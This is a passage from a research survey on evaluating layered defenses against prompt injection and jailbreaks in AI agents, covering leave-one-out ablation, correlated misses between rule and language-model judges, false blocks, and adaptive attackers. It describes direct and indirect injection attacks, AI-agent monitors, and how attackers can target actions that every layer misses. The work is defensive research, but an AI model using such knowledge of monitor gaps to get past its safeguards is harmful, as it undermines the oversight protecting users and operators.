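The researchers also surveyed 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, including their own earlier gateway. Sixteen measured the contributions of their components by removing or isolating them. Many of the 16 ran each layer alone or added layers one after another, which is not leave-one-out ablation. Five tried a different model in one of the stages, but none substituted a constant verdict. None reported the mix of attacks and benign inputs that reached a later stage, which matters most for the seven defenses that pass only doubtful or flagged inputs onward. The survey was not a systematic review, and the researchers used a language model to help code the papers.

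Only one of the 19 fully stated what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that monitors AI agents at Uber. A quick triage stage dismisses activity that is clearly benign, and a slower agent investigates the rest. When they removed triage, they sent everything to the slower agent. Recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, false alarms from zero to two, and the cost per task by 29%. Triage can only dismiss activity, so removing it was unlikely to lower recall except by chance. Its benefits are lower cost and fewer false alarms, so an ablation that reported only recall would have made it look harmful.

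Even when the deletion is clearly defined, recall figures may not be comparable, because some seem to leave out attacks. The benchmark contains 42 attacks, but the recall of 0.805 and the reported precision fit 33 detections out of 41. When Li and colleagues removed the stage's access to company policies, recall apparently rose from 0.667 to 0.675. These figures fit 28 of 42 attacks for the full system and 27 of 40 without the policies, so the small improvement may come only from missing runs.

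Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend reporting three things for any stage that receives routed inputs:

- the share of attacks among its inputs, how many of the inputs its "benign" verdict can release, and how many of those are benign;
- whether deletion released the stage's inputs, blocked them or sent them to a fallback, and which of the gateway's outcomes count as a block;
- the results with the verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign", and with a stronger classifier in the stage if one exists.

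The first two items need little extra work once the developers have done the constant runs. The third needs two runs in addition to the deletion run, plus one for the stronger classifier. For a gateway with a large band and a compute-heavy classifier, the constant runs can use little compute, since the experimenter can skip the classifier if it has no other effect.

How researchers count outcomes can matter as much as how they delete the stage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their earlier gateway, which can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. They compared versions with and without a language model that reviews some referrals. If a referral counts as a detection, both versions have a recall of 94.77%, and the reviewer's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. If only a block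 counts, the reviewer raises recall from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false positive rate from 1.51% to 4.73%.

The reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which reduced the share of traffic waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6%. It also recommended allowing 93 inputs, but a guard condition kept all of them in the queue. The reviewer had judged 90 of these inputs harmless, correctly for 57 and wrongly for 33. Whether the gateway should have acted on those verdicts depends on how many needless referrals the operator would accept to stop one attack.

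## Security layers that overlap

Unlike in the routed cascades above, every layer in many defenses examines the same input or proposed action, and any layer can block it. For example, a list of forbidden patterns and a language model may both check each command an agent proposes. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, so the effect of removing one layer depends on what the others miss.

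### Attacks that only one layer catches

Suppose layer A misses a share p_A of the attacks in a test set, layer B misses p_B, and both miss p_AB. Suppose also that every attack that passes the defense succeeds. Attack success is then p_AB with both layers and p_B without A, so the leave-one-out effect of A is

p_B − p_AB,

which is the share of attacks that A catches and B misses.

When two security layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, so removing either layer raises the miss rate by 9 percentage points. If 6% of attacks get past both, removing either raises it by only 4 points, even though each layer still misses 10% on its own.

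The correlation φ between the two layers' misses determines the joint miss rate:

p_AB = p_A p_B + φ√[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

The correlation φ is 0 if the layers' errors are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, a joint miss rate of 6% gives φ = (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.56. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

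With more than two layers, a layer's leave-one-out effect is the share of attacks that only that layer catches. Each attack counts toward at most one layer's effect, so the sum of the effects can't exceed the share of attacks that the whole defense stops. The difference between the two is the share that at least two layers catch.

### A weak layer or a good substitute

Suppose layers A and B together miss 6% of attacks, and removing A raises that to 10%. A could be a strong layer that misses 10% of attacks, including six of every ten that B misses. It could also be a weak layer that misses 60% of attacks independently of B, since 10% × 60% = 6%.

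Running A without B distinguishes these cases, because attack success would be 10% in one and 60% in the other. Leave-one-out ablation of a two-layer defense already includes this run. With three or more layers, every leave-one-out version still has at least two layers, so the developer has to add a run with A alone.

If layer A does well alone, the developer can look for its substitute by removing A together with a layer that might do the same job. In this kind of defense, removing two layers always increases the share of attacks that get through by at least the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. Any excess is the share of attacks that both layers catch and no other layer does.

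### Two published ablations

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that applies three checks to every tool call an agent proposes. The suitability check tests whether the agent should use that tool at all. The taint check tests whether the call serves the user's request, and the integrity check tests whether details such as the recipient of a message match that request. If a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and one chance to revise the call.

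The researchers removed each check and the self-correction step one at a time. In a direct injection, the malicious instruction comes from the user, and in an indirect one, it is hidden in material the agent reads.

| Removed part | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Suitability | 38.95% of direct injections succeed |
| Taint | 13.33% of indirect injections succeed |
| Integrity | 8.89% of indirect injections succeed |
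| Self-correction | Completion of users' tasks falls from 85.56% to 0% under direct injection, and from 66.67% to 13.33% under indirect injection |

In the main tests with GPT-4o, no direct injections and at most 1.69% of indirect ones succeeded against the complete defense. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the suitability check catches many direct injections that the other checks miss. Without any defense, 83% to 97% of direct injections succeeded, so the other two checks probably stopped more than half of them on their own.

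The indirect results are harder to interpret. Attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time with the taint check removed, but the average with no defense in the main tests was only 8.8%. The ablation probably used the strongest of the seven attacks, which succeeded 45.14% of the time against the undefended agent. The percentages for taint and integrity would fit 12 and 8 successes in 90 attacks. If that was the sample, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

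Ying and colleagues didn't remove any two checks together. Taint and integrity both compare the tool call with the user's request, so they may catch many of the same attacks. Only testing a version without both would show how many.

Self-correction is meant to let the user's task continue. The agent carries out the revised call without another check, so this step can let more attacks through but can't stop any that blocking alone would have missed. An ablation that reported only attack success would therefore make self-correction look useless or harmful.

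*AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends systems that use language models to recognize a person's activity from wearable sensors. A sanitizer cleans the input, a verifier compares the text with the sensor data, and a reasoner decides using several lines of reasoning. The full defense detected about 85% of attacks. Detection fell to 53–57% without the sanitizer, 46–49% without the verifier and 7–8% without the reasoner.

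These losses add up to more than 140 points, which would be impossible if each module could catch attacks on its own. The modules seem to depend on one another, which is plausible because each works on the previous module's output. However, the paper says the researchers disabled the modules "sequentially". If they left each module off while disabling the next, the losses would be about 30, 8 and 40 points, a total of less than 85. The labels on the results suggest that each version lacked only one module, but a list of the active modules in each version would have settled the question.

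The loss attributed to the reasoner is also surprisingly large given that the paper's timing figures assume it runs on only 20% of inputs. Removing it may also have disabled the agents that plan and carry out the defense, which the paper lists under the same heading. The ablation doesn't report attack success or false alarms. The complete defense detected 85% of attacks, but 27% to 42% of attacks still succeeded, so lost detections don't translate directly into additional successful attacks.

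### Rules and language models as judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same harmful actions, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, of which 560 should be blocked. One of the five layers was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models that judged each action. Each layer could allow, warn about or block an action, or request human review. The counts below treat every response except a block as a miss.

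The rules and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally accurate on the harmful actions: the rules missed 78 and the Haiku judge missed 76. A judge based on Claude Opus missed 61. The Opus judge and the rules both missed seven of the same actions, close to the 8.5 expected if their errors were independent. The two judges both missed 35, about four times as many as independence would predict. Removing the second layer from either pair leaves the Opus judge's 61 misses, so the leave-one-out effect was 54 actions for the rules and 26 for the Haiku judge.

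The same pattern held for the other pairs. Correlations between the rules and each judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and those between two judges from 0.33 to 0.60. Using judges from different developers didn't lower the correlations much. A DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the harmful actions, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the other judges.

Yang's counts are enough to work out a leave-one-out ablation of all five layers:

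| Layers in place | Harmful actions missed, out of 560 |
|---|---|
| Rules and four judges | 2 |
| Four judges without the rules | 19 |
| Rules and three judges | 2, 3, 3 or 4, depending on the missing judge |
| Rules alone | 78 |

Removing the four judges one at a time lets through 0, 1, 1 and 2 more harmful actions, but removing all four together lets through 76 more. Each judge catches 81% to 90% of the harmful actions on its own, so the other three catch nearly all of what a removed judge would have caught. A developer who looked only at the leave-one-out effects might wrongly conclude that none of the judges is needed.

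Yang also expresses overlap as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(p_joint)/ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the Opus and Haiku judges, n is ln(0.0625)/ln(0.122) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent layer would. Any two of the four main judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1. Even if one layer catches nothing that the other misses, n is 1 only when their miss rates are equal. Otherwise it is higher, so n needs to be compared with that minimum.

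Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole defense. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 86% of harmful actions overall.

The evidence that rules and judges fail independently has limits. Yang tested whether their errors were close enough to independent to be treated that way, and the data didn't establish that they were. The rules' developers had also tuned or patched them using two of the three collections of actions, and on the third, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions. When Yang tried 558 risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed more than half, and the rules and judges missed many of the same ones.

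The results also depend on how requests for human review are counted. One judge requested review for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 9.8% if these requests count as misses and 1.4% if they count as catches, so the right figure depends on whether someone will review those actions.

### When the correlation says little

A high correlation may show only that some attacks are easier than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. An automated attacker searched separately for a way past each safeguard, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

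For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the average correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, so these correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation for these pairs from 0.59 to 0.17. Yang made a similar adjustment for pairs of judges, but difficulty explained anywhere from 32% to 62% of their joint failures, depending on how it was measured.

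These correlations also compare different prompts, because the attacker wrote new ones for each safeguard. The formula for the leave-one-out effect requires both layers to receive the same input. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts through every safeguard, two had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything.

The guard model had the opposite problem, since it missed only 3% of attacks. Suppose it misses three attacks out of 100 and another layer misses 73. If the other layer misses all three, φ is 0.11, the highest value possible with these miss rates. If it misses two of them, φ is −0.03, and if it misses one, φ is −0.16. A single attack can therefore change the sign of φ. If the guard misses nothing, φ is undefined because its formula becomes 0/0. On a second model, where the guard missed about 1% of attacks, the correlation between two runs against the guard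 itself ranged from −0.01 to 0.70.

A low correlation for such a layer is therefore not evidence that its failures are independent of the others'. Its leave-one-out effect is still easy to measure:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Removing the guard lowers security by 55 points, while removing all six other safeguards lowers it by less than one. Unlike Yang's judges, these six contribute little because they are weak. When used alone, each left attack success between 65% and 75%.

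Testing layers separately can't replace running the combined defense. If an attack succeeded only on requests that got past each of the six safeguards when tested separately, it would succeed 47% of the time, but it succeeded 57% of the time against the combination. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, but together they refused 83. One safeguard adds instructions to the prompt and another gives the model altered copies of it, so layers can change each other's input and the model's behavior, although the leave-one-out formula assumes they don't.

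### False blocks and unfinished tasks

On a fixed set of inputs, adding a layer that can only block never raises attack success. An ablation that measures only attack success will therefore never show that such a layer should be removed, however many legitimate requests it blocks. For the seven jailbreak safeguards, keeping only the guard would raise attack success by less than one percentage point and reduce refusals of harmless requests from 83% to 26%.

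A layer's leave-one-out effect on false blocks is the share of legitimate inputs that it alone blocks. Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false blocks. If two layers each block 5% of legitimate inputs independently, together they block 9.75%. If their blocks overlap on 3% of legitimate inputs, the total is 7%. Similar layers may therefore add little security but also do little extra harm to legitimate users.

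False alarms can also explain an apparent improvement in security. When requests for review counted as catches, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge in Yang's study missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions, and the Claude Sonnet 5 judge missed 95. But the Sonnet 4.6 judge also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, while the Sonnet 5 judge did so on four. The data were also collected under different conditions, so the model version may not account for the whole difference.

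The rate of false blocks on harmless inputs doesn't measure whether users can finish their tasks during an attack. Ying and colleagues compared AgentVisor with DataSentinel, a detector that stops the agent, and therefore the user's task, when it finds an injection. With DataSentinel, fewer than 4% of direct injections succeeded, but the agent completed 89% of users' tasks without an attack and at most 3% under attack. With AgentVisor, no direct injections succeeded, and the agent completed 74% to 93% of tasks under attack.

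On the benchmark for indirect injections, another detector, a small classifier called DeBERTa, reduced task completion from 85% to 40% when no attack was present. An ablation of a defense therefore needs to measure attack success, false blocks on legitimate inputs, and task completion with and without attacks, all on the same version of the system and at the same thresholds.

### Attackers who adapt to the remaining layers

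A test on a fixed set of attacks shows what removing a layer would do if attackers did not react. A real attacker may look for weaknesses in the layers that remain. If A catches 4% of the test attacks that B misses, an attacker facing only B could concentrate on attacks of that kind, and the share of attacks caught could fall by far more than 4 points. But if the attacker can already find attacks that both layers miss, A may contribute almost nothing even while it is in place.

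A low joint miss rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing both layers, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Yang didn't test an adaptive attacker and warns that the apparent independence of rules and judges doesn't guarantee protection against someone who targets the actions that both miss.

The attacker can also change which layer looks most important. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests with a different automated attacker that tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. It succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model and 19% against the guard, so the guard's advantage shrank from 71 percentage points to about 3. A system prompt that encouraged the model to refuse had made no difference against the original attacker, but it cut this attacker's success rate to 7%. An ablation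 with only one of these attackers would give a misleading ranking of the layers for the other.

Developers can replay the same attacks after removing a layer, or let an attacker search again against each reduced version. Replaying isolates the layer's effect on those inputs. A new search better estimates the risk of deploying the reduced system, but the comparison is fair only if the attacker searches equally hard against every version. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main tests, searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked against the undefended model, so attacks on safeguarded models involved more search in total. This helps explain why attack success was slightly higher with some safeguards than with none.

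Ying and colleagues tested attacks aimed at AgentVisor's checking layer, and none succeeded. But they ran the attacks against the complete defense, so the result doesn't show how well the remaining checks would stop an attacker who knew that one was missing.
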